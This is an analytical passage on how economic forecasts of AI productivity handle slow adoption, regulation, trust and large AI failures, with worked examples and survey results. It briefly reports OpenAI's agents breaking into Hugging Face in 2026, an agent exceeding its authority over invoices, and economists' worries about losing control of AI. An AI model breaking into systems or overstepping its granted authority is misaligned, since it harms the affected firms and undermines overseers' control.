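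A hypothetical economy and the OECD formula can show how much a delay could matter. In this economy, AI can help with 40% of tasks and raises productivity on them by 30%. Adoption grows by four percentage points a year until it reaches 40% in year ten, then stops. The gain in year ten is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.40, or 4.8%.

Suppose a run of bad failures stops any more firms from adopting AI in years four and five, while firms already using it continue. Or suppose adoption never pauses, but a quarter of the firms that would eventually have adopted AI never trust it enough to do so, and adoption stops at 30%.

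| Case | Adoption in year ten | Productivity gain in year ten | Extra output over ten years, as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 40% | 4.8% | 26.4% |
| Two-year pause, then the old pace | 32% | 3.8% | 20.2% |
| Two-year pause, then firms catch up at once | 40% | 4.8% | 25.0% |
| Adoption stops at 30% | 30% | 3.6% | 24.2% |

Within the ten years, the pause reduces output more than the lower ceiling does, even if adoption resumes at the old pace, because the pause comes early and delays all later adoption. But the paused economy reaches 40% in year 12 and loses nothing from then on. The economy with the lower ceiling keeps losing 1.2% of output every year, and by year 14 its total loss is larger.

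The third row may be the most realistic version of a pause, because a firm that waits two years can buy the newest system without first working through the ones it missed. If most firms did that, even a complete two-year pause would remove only about 5% of the ten-year total.

A forecaster who accounts for slower adoption has to avoid subtracting the same failures twice. A firm that won't let an agent pay its invoices loses the saving but also avoids mistaken payments. Suppose 30 of 100 similar firms don't adopt AI, and failures reduce the other 70 firms' gains by a fifth. That leaves 70% × 80%, or 56%, of the projected gain. Subtracting 30% for non-adopters and then a fifth of the original total for failures would leave only 50%.

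### The IMF's study of Europe

In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) let adoption vary with wages rather than with AI failures. They applied Acemoglu's formula to 31 countries, starting from his assumption that firms could profitably use AI for 23% of exposed tasks. They then compared AI use across European countries and industries with wages, interest rates, electricity prices, workers' education and a few other possible causes.

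Wages explained the differences best. In the version the economists used, each extra euro of hourly pay was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point in the share of firms using AI, probably because firms with higher-paid clerks save more by automating their work. The economists estimated that US workers earn about €9.60 an hour more than Europeans, so they lowered the adoption rate for Europe by 5 percentage points, to 18%. In their preferred scenario, AI raises European TFP by about 1.1% in total over five years.

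None of the causes Misch and colleagues tested measures how well AI systems work or how much firms trust them. The cost of AI could matter far more than trust. They cite an estimate by Svanberg's team that much cheaper AI could raise the US adoption rate to around 80%, which would make the gains about three and a half times as large. None of the delays in the table above changes the gains by nearly as much.

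They also estimated how much three kinds of regulation might reduce the gains. The first was national licensing and training rules for particular occupations, and most of these rules predate generative AI. The second was the AI Act, the European Union's main AI safety law. The third was data privacy law, which they assumed would discourage the use of AI in information technology, finance and health.

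They had no measurement of how much these rules discourage AI, so they assumed that exposure would be half as large wherever a rule applied. On that assumption, privacy laws reduce the productivity gain by 10%, and the AI Act and the occupational rules by around 15% each. All three together reduce it by well over 30%, from 1.1% to less than 0.8%.

The economists call this an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that exposure is halved. In the formula, halving exposure in a group of tasks halves the gain from them, so a 15% loss means the group supplied about 30% of the total gain. The loss would be about 30% if the AI Act stopped all use of AI in those tasks, and about 3% if it discouraged only a tenth of that use.

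Misch and colleagues assumed that the AI Act would discourage AI use mainly in applications the law treats as high-risk and in tasks Acemoglu calls hard, such as diagnosing a patient. Acemoglu expected AI to save much less labour on hard tasks, but their preferred scenario applies the same 27% labour saving to every exposed task. It may therefore overstate the gain lost to the AI Act.

### Does anyone count what the rules prevent?

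Rules could raise output by preventing mistakes that cost the firm money, preventing harm to other people, or making buyers trust AI enough to use it more. The European study can't capture these effects because it fixes the labour saving, leaves out harm to others, and bases adoption on wages. Regulation can enter its formula only by lowering exposure, so it can only reduce the estimated gain.

Misch and colleagues say their study is "not a comprehensive cost-benefit analysis", and there is a good case for limiting it this way. They wanted to know how much productivity Europe might give up, and a government can use that number while weighing the benefits separately. Much of what privacy law protects wouldn't show up in TFP, and nobody has good data on the failures that a law prevented.

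The rules' benefits would also have to be large to make up for the lost output. If the three kinds of rules together lower the gain by 30%, the tasks they affect account for about 60% of it, or 0.66 of the 1.1 points, and the rules halve that to 0.33. To break even on output, the rules would have to prevent failures that would otherwise have removed half of the gain from those tasks. Anthropic's correction for unsuccessful tasks removed between a third and a little under half of its estimate, so preventing every ordinary error probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

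But this calculation also assumes that the rules would discourage half of AI use in the affected tasks. If they discouraged only a tenth, they would break even by preventing failures worth a tenth of the gain, which is much more plausible. A policymaker who quotes the 30% figure without this assumption leaves out that it depends on a guess about how strongly firms react to rules.

Trust could also offset some of the loss by raising adoption. With 30% less exposure, Europe would recover its 1.1% if the adoption rate rose from 18% to about 26%. That is a big increase, and it would be hard to show that regulation caused it.

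In other projections, better regulation leads to faster adoption. In the IMF's model of the world economy, adaptable and well-enforced laws raise a country's gains through the preparedness index. Misch and colleagues note that the OECD economists used the same index to set adoption rates for different countries. More regulation lowers the gains in the European study, but these results could both be right, since the index measures how well a legal system works and the European study measures particular restrictions. A firm might welcome a clear rule on who pays for an agent's mistakes but resent one that requires a licensed professional to repeat the agent's work.

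In a later summary, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) wrote that Europe's gains depend on a deeper single market and on regulation that adapts as AI changes. Their advice is as much about improving rules as reducing them.

### What holds firms and workers back

The surveys of 2026 disagree about how much fear of errors matters, partly because they asked different people different questions.

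Among small British businesses that already use software, 65% named reliability and accuracy as a top barrier to adopting AI, 51% named data security and privacy, and 33% named regulation, according to YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK*. Errors therefore seem to be the main obstacle.

The UK government's first survey, *AI Adoption Research*, suggests that worries about failures are not the main barrier to adoption. It found that only 16% of businesses used AI and 80% neither used it nor planned to. Many businesses worried about data security and accuracy, but for most of them these worries didn't prevent or delay the use of AI. About half saw AI as irrelevant to what they do, according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026). Fewer mistakes alone would not give those businesses a reason to use it.

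Across the OECD, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, as did 52% of large firms. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) lists the obstacles in the OECD's report as finance, infrastructure, skills, setup costs, legal uncertainty, and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems. In another OECD report, half of the small and medium-sized firms that didn't use generative AI said they lacked the skills. CIOtrends' *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá* adds that some worried about legal risk and spreading misleading content.

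The European Central Bank (ECB) asked workers instead of firms. InfoCom's *ΕΚΤ* (2026) reports that people who didn't use AI at work most often blamed a lack of skills and worries about privacy and security. They mentioned existing rules less often, and support for rules was strong even among regular users. In contrast, Misch and colleagues cite a German survey in which firms saw regulation as the most important barrier. But workers rarely deal with compliance, so they may not notice when a rule has kept their employer from buying AI tools.

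Errors matter more once people have started using AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports that workers in the ECB survey who used AI but got no more done most often blamed the time needed to check and correct its output. Others said AI didn't suit their tasks or worried about keeping control. For these workers, a forecaster should lower the gain per task and leave the adoption rate unchanged.

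Firms can also adopt AI without trusting it very far. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed 196 financial firms and found that 80% were using AI agents but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. Most of these firms would turn down the invoice-paying agent, or only let it suggest payments for a person to approve.

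An adoption rate doesn't show whether firms limit what AI can do, because a bank whose agents only make suggestions still counts as a user. The OECD's upper estimate of 0.6 points a year assumes that developers connect AI to a firm's other software, which makes it useful for more tasks. If firms didn't give AI the authority it needs for those extra tasks, the estimate would fall to a little over 0.4 points, even with adoption at 40%.

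For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, already far above the OECD's 40%. But executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Very few of these firms could be getting the 30% gain per task that the OECD assumes.

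### Would more control slow adoption or speed it up?

In an IBM survey of 100 senior AI leaders in the UK, 77% said that risk, governance and compliance processes slowed AI down, according to ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*. This supports the IMF's choice to treat rules as a cost.

The same IBM survey covered more than 1,500 AI leaders in other countries and contains some evidence for the opposite view. The fifth or so of leaders whose AI projects had the best results were almost four times as likely as the others to be able to adjust or pause a running AI system without major disruption, and their successful projects spread through the company almost six months sooner. A manager who can stop an agent on the day it goes wrong takes less risk by trying it early. But well-run companies are probably better at both controlling AI and spreading its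 use, and IBM sells AI and advice on managing it, so this is weak evidence that control itself speeds adoption.

A lack of insurance could also slow adoption. Suppose an agent saves a small firm $60,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. If an insurer covers the loss for $30,000 a year, the firm gains $30,000 without bearing the risk and will probably buy the agent. If the insurer excludes losses caused by AI, the expected gain is $40,000, but one bad year could bankrupt the firm. A cautious owner would refuse, though a large bank might take the risk.

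Acemoglu's formula assumes that firms use AI wherever the average benefit exceeds the cost, so it can't account for a firm that declines to use AI because its insurance excludes AI failures. Such an exclusion would be understandable if one fault in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of an insurer's customers in the same week. A firm without insurance can try to make its AI supplier pay for the losses. Lewis Silkin notes that liability has become one of the points financial firms negotiate in AI contracts.

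### After the failures of 2026

After that year's failures, OpenAI paused training and shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, and Anthropic paused some training too. A training pause delays the next improvement, but customers can keep using the models they have. If the delay held back adoption by six months in the imaginary economy above, the gain in year ten would be about 4.6% instead of 4.8%.

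When a developer withholds a release, customers may also avoid some losses. A projection can't show this benefit because it doesn't include those losses.

AI use seems to have kept growing so far. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 44% of employed people in the ECB survey used AI at work at least weekly. On average, workers expected 46% of people in their industry to be using it within five years, up from 34% when the ECB asked a year earlier. In October, 87% of small businesses in a survey by the software company Intuit used AI regularly, compared with 48% in July 2024, according to TechRadar's *UK SMBs are now using more AI than their American counterparts*.

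Intuit's figure of 88% for regular use among small British firms is hard to believe for businesses in general. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, found in June that only 18% of firms with ten or more employees used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Intuit's trend is more useful, and it shows no sign of a retreat. Most official surveys came too early to detect one. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 British firms, but its interviews finished in April.

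Adoption may be ahead of what the IMF assumed. The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* cites an earlier ECB post in which 52% of eurozone workers used AI and the typical user saved three hours a week, or nearly 8% of working time. If every user saved that much, the total would be about 4% of all working time. Since wages are a little over half of costs, that would cut costs by roughly 2%, about twice what Misch and colleagues projected for five years. Workers may overestimate the time they save, as the programmers in METR's first experiment did, and some of that time may not go into extra output. Still, these figures don't suggest that distrust is holding Europe below the IMF's projection.

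Most firms could also still give the work back to people if they had to. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published on 1 December 2026, found little sign of widespread job losses in its new surveys of employers and workers. According to Biznis Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, 11% of the employers using AI had reduced their staff in the past year and 39% had increased it, and only 9% of those making cuts said AI was the main reason. A firm that still employs its clerks can switch off a faulty agent and lose only the savings from using it. Switching it off would be harder if, over ten years, AI had replaced as many workers as Goldman Sachs expects.

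The growth in use after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 suggests that failures of this kind don't slow adoption much. A shop that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements had little reason to stop because of the break-in. But its owner might react very differently to a fault in the product she uses to pay her suppliers.

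## Do surveys, scenarios and growth models allow for large failures?

The break-in at Hugging Face cost a tiny fraction of GDP. Forecasting a failure that cost a country a fifth of its output would require a different approach from the task-based estimates. Surveys and scenarios could include such a loss. Survey respondents can allow for anything they think might happen, including AI systems that nobody can stop. Some forecasters worry about this, but their published numbers hardly reflect it.

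### A survey of five groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 27 people who work for AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours.

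Respondents forecast average yearly US GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, both overall and under each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario about a 39% chance, the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid scenario 14%.

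The median economist expected overall growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely above the recent 2.4%. If AI progressed rapidly, the median forecast was 3.3% for the first period and 3.5% for the second. The table gives the medians for 2045–2049 and combines the company staff and policy researchers as AI experts. The "bad case" is the 10th percentile, meaning the respondent saw only a 10% chance of lower growth.

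| Group | Overall forecast | Overall, bad case | Rapid AI progress | Rapid, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| General public | 3.0% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

The scenarios differ only in what AI can do. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and technical difficulties could delay AI's use, but let them judge by how much. AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so respondents who imagined rapid progress were already assuming reliable systems.

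Reliable systems can still exceed their authority, as the invoice-splitting agent does. Respondents could allow for that in their growth forecasts, but the three scenarios do not differ on this point.

### What the bad cases leave out

The economists' bad case is better in the rapid scenario than overall, at 1.0% a year compared with 0.4%. It should be worse if they thought rapid AI progress carried a large risk of disaster. The AI experts' and the public's bad cases also improve, while the superforecasters' stays the same. Karger and colleagues also compared their results with another expert panel from February 2026, in which the economists' bad case improved from 0.9% to 1.9%.

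Most respondents therefore seem to put the chance that rapid AI progress causes an economic collapse in those years below 10%. Their answers contain very little information about lower-probability risks. For example, if an economist ranked 100 equally likely futures by growth, then changed the worst two from a recession to the end of civilisation, her median and 10th percentile would stay the same.

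To combine the answers, Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's percentiles. For GDP growth they used the normal distribution, or bell curve, which makes extreme outcomes very unlikely. The median answers for rapid progress in 2045–2049 were 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0% for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If an economist gave those answers, the bell curve fitted to them would put the chance that output shrinks by 10% a year for five years at less than one in 100 million. She might have put the chance at 2%, but she couldn't have expressed that with three percentiles. The choice of curve doesn't affect the medians in the table.

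A disaster's effect on the forecasts also depends on when it happens. A disaster in 2037 would fall between the two forecast periods, and growth in the late 2040s might even be faster than usual because the economy was still recovering. If a 20% loss came in 2047 instead, and growth was otherwise 3.5%, the average for 2045–2049 would be about −1% a year.

Large failures appear more in economists' written reasons than in their numbers. To explain why AI might add only modestly to growth, economists most often cited slow adoption by firms. But extreme outcomes under rapid progress, including threats to human survival, political upheaval and unrest, were also among their most frequent themes. One economist wrote that people could lose control of AI systems or of global stability, and that this could destroy most of civilisation, "thus reducing GDP growth to 0".

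Zero growth is far too high an estimate for such an event. If output fell by 90% over five years, growth would average −37% a year. The economist may have been thinking of the years after the collapse, when a much smaller economy could stay flat or even boom.

Another forecaster gave "brittle deployment in complex domains" as one reason rapid progress makes growth harder to predict. The forecasts therefore probably already include some allowance for AI failures, mixed in with allowances for ageing populations, trade wars and electricity shortages.

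The survey also asked economists how six policies would affect growth, including retraining, a universal basic income and a programme that would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on faster AI research and infrastructure. They expected the AI programme to raise growth the most. None of the six was a programme to make AI easier to control, so the survey doesn't estimate how such a programme would affect growth.

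All the answers also predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A new survey might find that more economists worry about control, or that they see the break-in as a small and quickly contained problem.

### What do forecasters disagree about?

Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks economists agree fairly well on what very capable AI would do to growth but differ on how soon it will arrive. Karger and colleagues tested this claim and reached the opposite conclusion.

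Suppose two economists both see a 10% chance of rapid AI progress, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 6%. They disagree about its economic effects. If both expect 6% growth from rapid progress, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 50%, they disagree about how likely it is.

Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 by source. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The results for 2045–2049 were similar.

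Cunningham may still be right about the most extreme forecasts. Korinek and Suh project 18% growth a year on the assumption that AI can do all work within 20 years, and Acemoglu makes no such assumption. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include people with such extreme views, and that two respondents could take the same label to mean different AI abilities. Cunningham's claim is weaker for forecasts closer to the middle. For example, Acemoglu and Arnon disagreed about exposure even though they used the same ratings of what AI can do.

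In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Anton Shenk argued that economists' forecasts differ because they disagree about which tasks AI will be able to do, how much institutions will slow it down, and whether it can automate innovation. Shenk calculated that the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

The top of that range, 30% yearly growth, comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't personally expect US growth that high over the next ten years. Shenk also calls the difference between Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18% "25-fold", but the first figure covers ten years and the second covers one, so the yearly gap is about 250-fold.

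Neither comparison lists controllability as a point of dispute. Cunningham's table has columns for growth, labour's share of income, employment, computing power and the benefit to consumers. Only the entry for Acemoglu mentions that some uses of AI could do harm. Shenk discusses reliability and legal liability as reasons firms might adopt AI slowly, so in his account failures delay the gains but don't cause losses. He suggests that governments watch wages, adoption and scientific productivity to see which forecast is right. A count of serious AI incidents and their costs would be a useful addition.

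Controllability is arguably already part of the disputes that Shenk lists, since a forecaster who expects uncontrollable AI can assume that it will do fewer tasks or spread more slowly. Karger and colleagues' result could also include disagreement about control, since it covers every difference of opinion about growth within a scenario. But most of the written reasons concern adoption and institutions, so disagreement about control is probably a small part of the result.

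Two economists could agree on all three of Shenk's questions and still disagree about the result. Suppose both expect 40% of firms to use agents by 2035, for the same tasks and with the same effect on research. One thinks the agents will stay within their limits, and the other expects a fault in a popular model to stop payments across the country for a month. Their forecasts should differ, for a reason none of the three questions covers. Controllability is therefore a separate dispute, but nearly all published forecasts leave it out.

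Allowing for large failures matters most in the highest forecasts. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, machines replace scarce human labour so completely that wages fall by about 85%. Such an economy depends on its AI systems for nearly everything, so a fault in them could cost far more than in Acemoglu's model, where AI affects 4.6% of output.

Epoch's model has a related weakness. It assumes a planner who chooses the level of AI investment that is best for a typical household, which comes to around $25 trillion for 2025. Cunningham's summary of the model's assumptions does not include any risk that the resulting systems do serious damage. A planner who accounted for this risk might invest much less, or spend part of the money on safety.

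According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 a roughly 50% chance if AI can broadly replace human labour. They list alignment among the possible constraints, arguing that a failure to align AI could prevent that growth.

### The IMF's runaway scenario

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that the IMF held in December 2025. On the second day, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts discussed two scenarios for the next five years. The organisers wanted to prepare for events that ordinary forecasts miss, so in both scenarios AI reaches the level of human experts as quickly as the heads of leading AI companies predict.

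The scenarios differ in how fast AI spreads. In the baseline, regulation, public resistance and infrastructure shortages hold it back, and in 2027 investors begin to doubt that it will pay off. In the other, called "runaway diffusion", AI spreads rapidly with few restrictions. "Runaway" refers to this rapid adoption, not to AI systems escaping control.

In both scenarios, the harms come mainly from firms using AI that works, and no AI system escapes control. People lose their jobs and can't repay their loans, which weakens the banks. A few technology companies become so large that much of the financial system depends on them. The closest thing to a large AI failure is in the stock market, where AI trading programs may all buy or sell at once and make prices swing, even if each program is doing exactly what its owner wants.

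The two scenarios also differ on supervision. In the baseline, the cost of human supervision slows the use of AI in services. In the runaway scenario, AI works in finance, health care and education with very little supervision, some firms have no employees, and robots build more robots. Reducing supervision speeds up growth, and the scenario includes no failures that supervisors would have caught.

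Barhoumi and colleagues mention "controllability" once, when reporting a discussion from the workshop's first day, as one of several highly uncertain aspects of AI development. Participants also talked about outside audits, licences and liability for the most advanced models.

There are good reasons for leaving control out of the scenarios themselves. By assuming the same technology in both, the organisers let participants concentrate on how fast it spreads and what governments should do about taxes, banks and unemployment. Governments will need advice on those subjects even if every AI system stays within its limits. A third scenario in which AI systems exceeded their limits would have suited the aim of preparing for unlikely events, but it would also have needed experts in a different subject.

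Barhoumi and colleagues raise human extinction indirectly, by citing Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who argue that inflation-adjusted interest rates should rise if investors expect either very fast growth or a serious threat to human survival. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years or to have died by then. When fewer people save, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

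Barhoumi and colleagues find little evidence in current interest rates that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon. By the same reasoning, there is little evidence that they expect a catastrophe soon. This is only weak reassurance, because investors can be wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster might affect rates too little to be noticed among other influences.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's 2025 chart of possible paths for GDP includes one in which humanity goes extinct. Output would then be zero permanently, so the effect on a forecaster's average depends on how likely she thinks extinction is.

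### Why a moderate risk barely changes the average

The best defence of leaving large failures out of a GDP projection is that they may hardly change the average. Suppose AI will raise GDP by 7%, as Goldman Sachs estimated for the world, but there is a 2% chance that it instead leaves GDP 20% lower. The expected gain is

0.98 × 7% + 0.02 × (−20%) = 6.46%

The risk of a very deep depression has lowered the projection by only about half a percentage point. Goldman Sachs' result varies far more than that depending on which of its adoption assumptions is used.

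This example exaggerates the effect of a temporary disaster because it assumes that output stays 20% lower. If the loss lasted one year out of ten and GDP then returned to its higher path, the average gain over the decade would fall only from 7% to about 6.95%. A forecaster who says AI will probably raise GDP by about 7% would have no reason to change her headline figure.

The defence is weaker for small projected gains. Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by about 1% over ten years, and the same 2% chance of a lasting 20% loss would lower the expected gain to about 0.6%. A loss that large seems unlikely if AI's failures stay within the tasks it does, because he expects it to affect only 4.6% of the economy. But an agent that breaks into a power company's computers could stop work at firms that have never used AI.

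The 2% probability is also invented. At 10%, the expected gain falls from 7% to 4.3%, and at 26% it disappears. A forecaster couldn't work out which probability to use from ten years without such a loss.

### When people care about more than the average

An average treats a loss of $1,000 as exactly cancelling a gain of $1,000. Most people don't see it that way if the loss means missing the rent and the gain means a better holiday. Economists call this risk aversion, and often describe it with a formula for how much satisfaction, or utility, a person gets from consuming an amount *c*:

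*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − *γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*)

The number *γ* measures how cautious the person is. At *γ* = 1, where the formula becomes the natural logarithm of *c*, she would risk at most half her consumption on a coin toss that could double it. At *γ* = 3, she would risk at most about 24%.

The table applies this to a 7% gain that comes with some chance of a lasting loss. The last two columns give the certain gain each person would consider as good as the gamble.

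| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Average gain | Worth to someone with *γ* = 1 | Worth to someone with *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2% | 20% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 50% | 5.9% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 90% | 5.1% | 2.0% | −41% |

Caution makes little difference to the value of the gamble with a 2% chance of a 20% loss. Even the more cautious person values it at 6.2%, so the defence of the projections still holds.

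It fails for the 90% loss. The average gain is still 5.1%, but the more cautious person would rather give up 41% of her consumption for certain than take the gamble. A modest change in *γ* turns a good bet into a very bad one, and economists disagree about the right value. A forecaster could reasonably leave a calculation this sensitive out of a GDP projection, but she shouldn't then present the projection as a measure of whether AI is worth the risk.

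Extending the formula to cover extinction requires one more number, because it means comparing being alive with being dead. The economist Charles Jones studies the trade-off between growth and catastrophe in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. The example here uses invented figures, not his, to show how risk aversion affects such a choice.

Suppose people value a year of life at five times a year's consumption. Roughly speaking, they would want 5% more consumption to accept an extra 1% chance of death. Call this value *v*, and let *g* be the extra utility that AI brings each year if all goes well. The highest chance of extinction *p* that people would accept is the one at which taking the risk is just as good as staying without AI:

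(1 − *p*) × (*v* + *g*) = *v*, so *p* = *g* ÷ (*v* + *g*)

For a 7% rise in consumption, *g* is about 0.07 and the highest acceptable risk of extinction is a little over 1%, whether *γ* is 1 or 3. If AI made everyone ten times richer, the person with *γ* = 1 would accept a risk of up to 32%, but the person with *γ* = 3 would accept only 9%. No amount of money would raise her limit much, because further consumption adds almost nothing to her life once she is rich, and extinction would still end it.

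Both people in the example would turn down an offer of AI with a 2% chance of extinction and a 7% gain in GDP otherwise. Someone who considered only expected GDP would accept, because it is 4.9% higher than without AI.

They might change their minds if AI also improved medicine. If it lengthened everyone's remaining life by a tenth as well as raising consumption by 7%, the highest acceptable risk for both would rise from a little over 1% to about 10%. GDP doesn't count the extra years as a benefit either, only what people produce during them.
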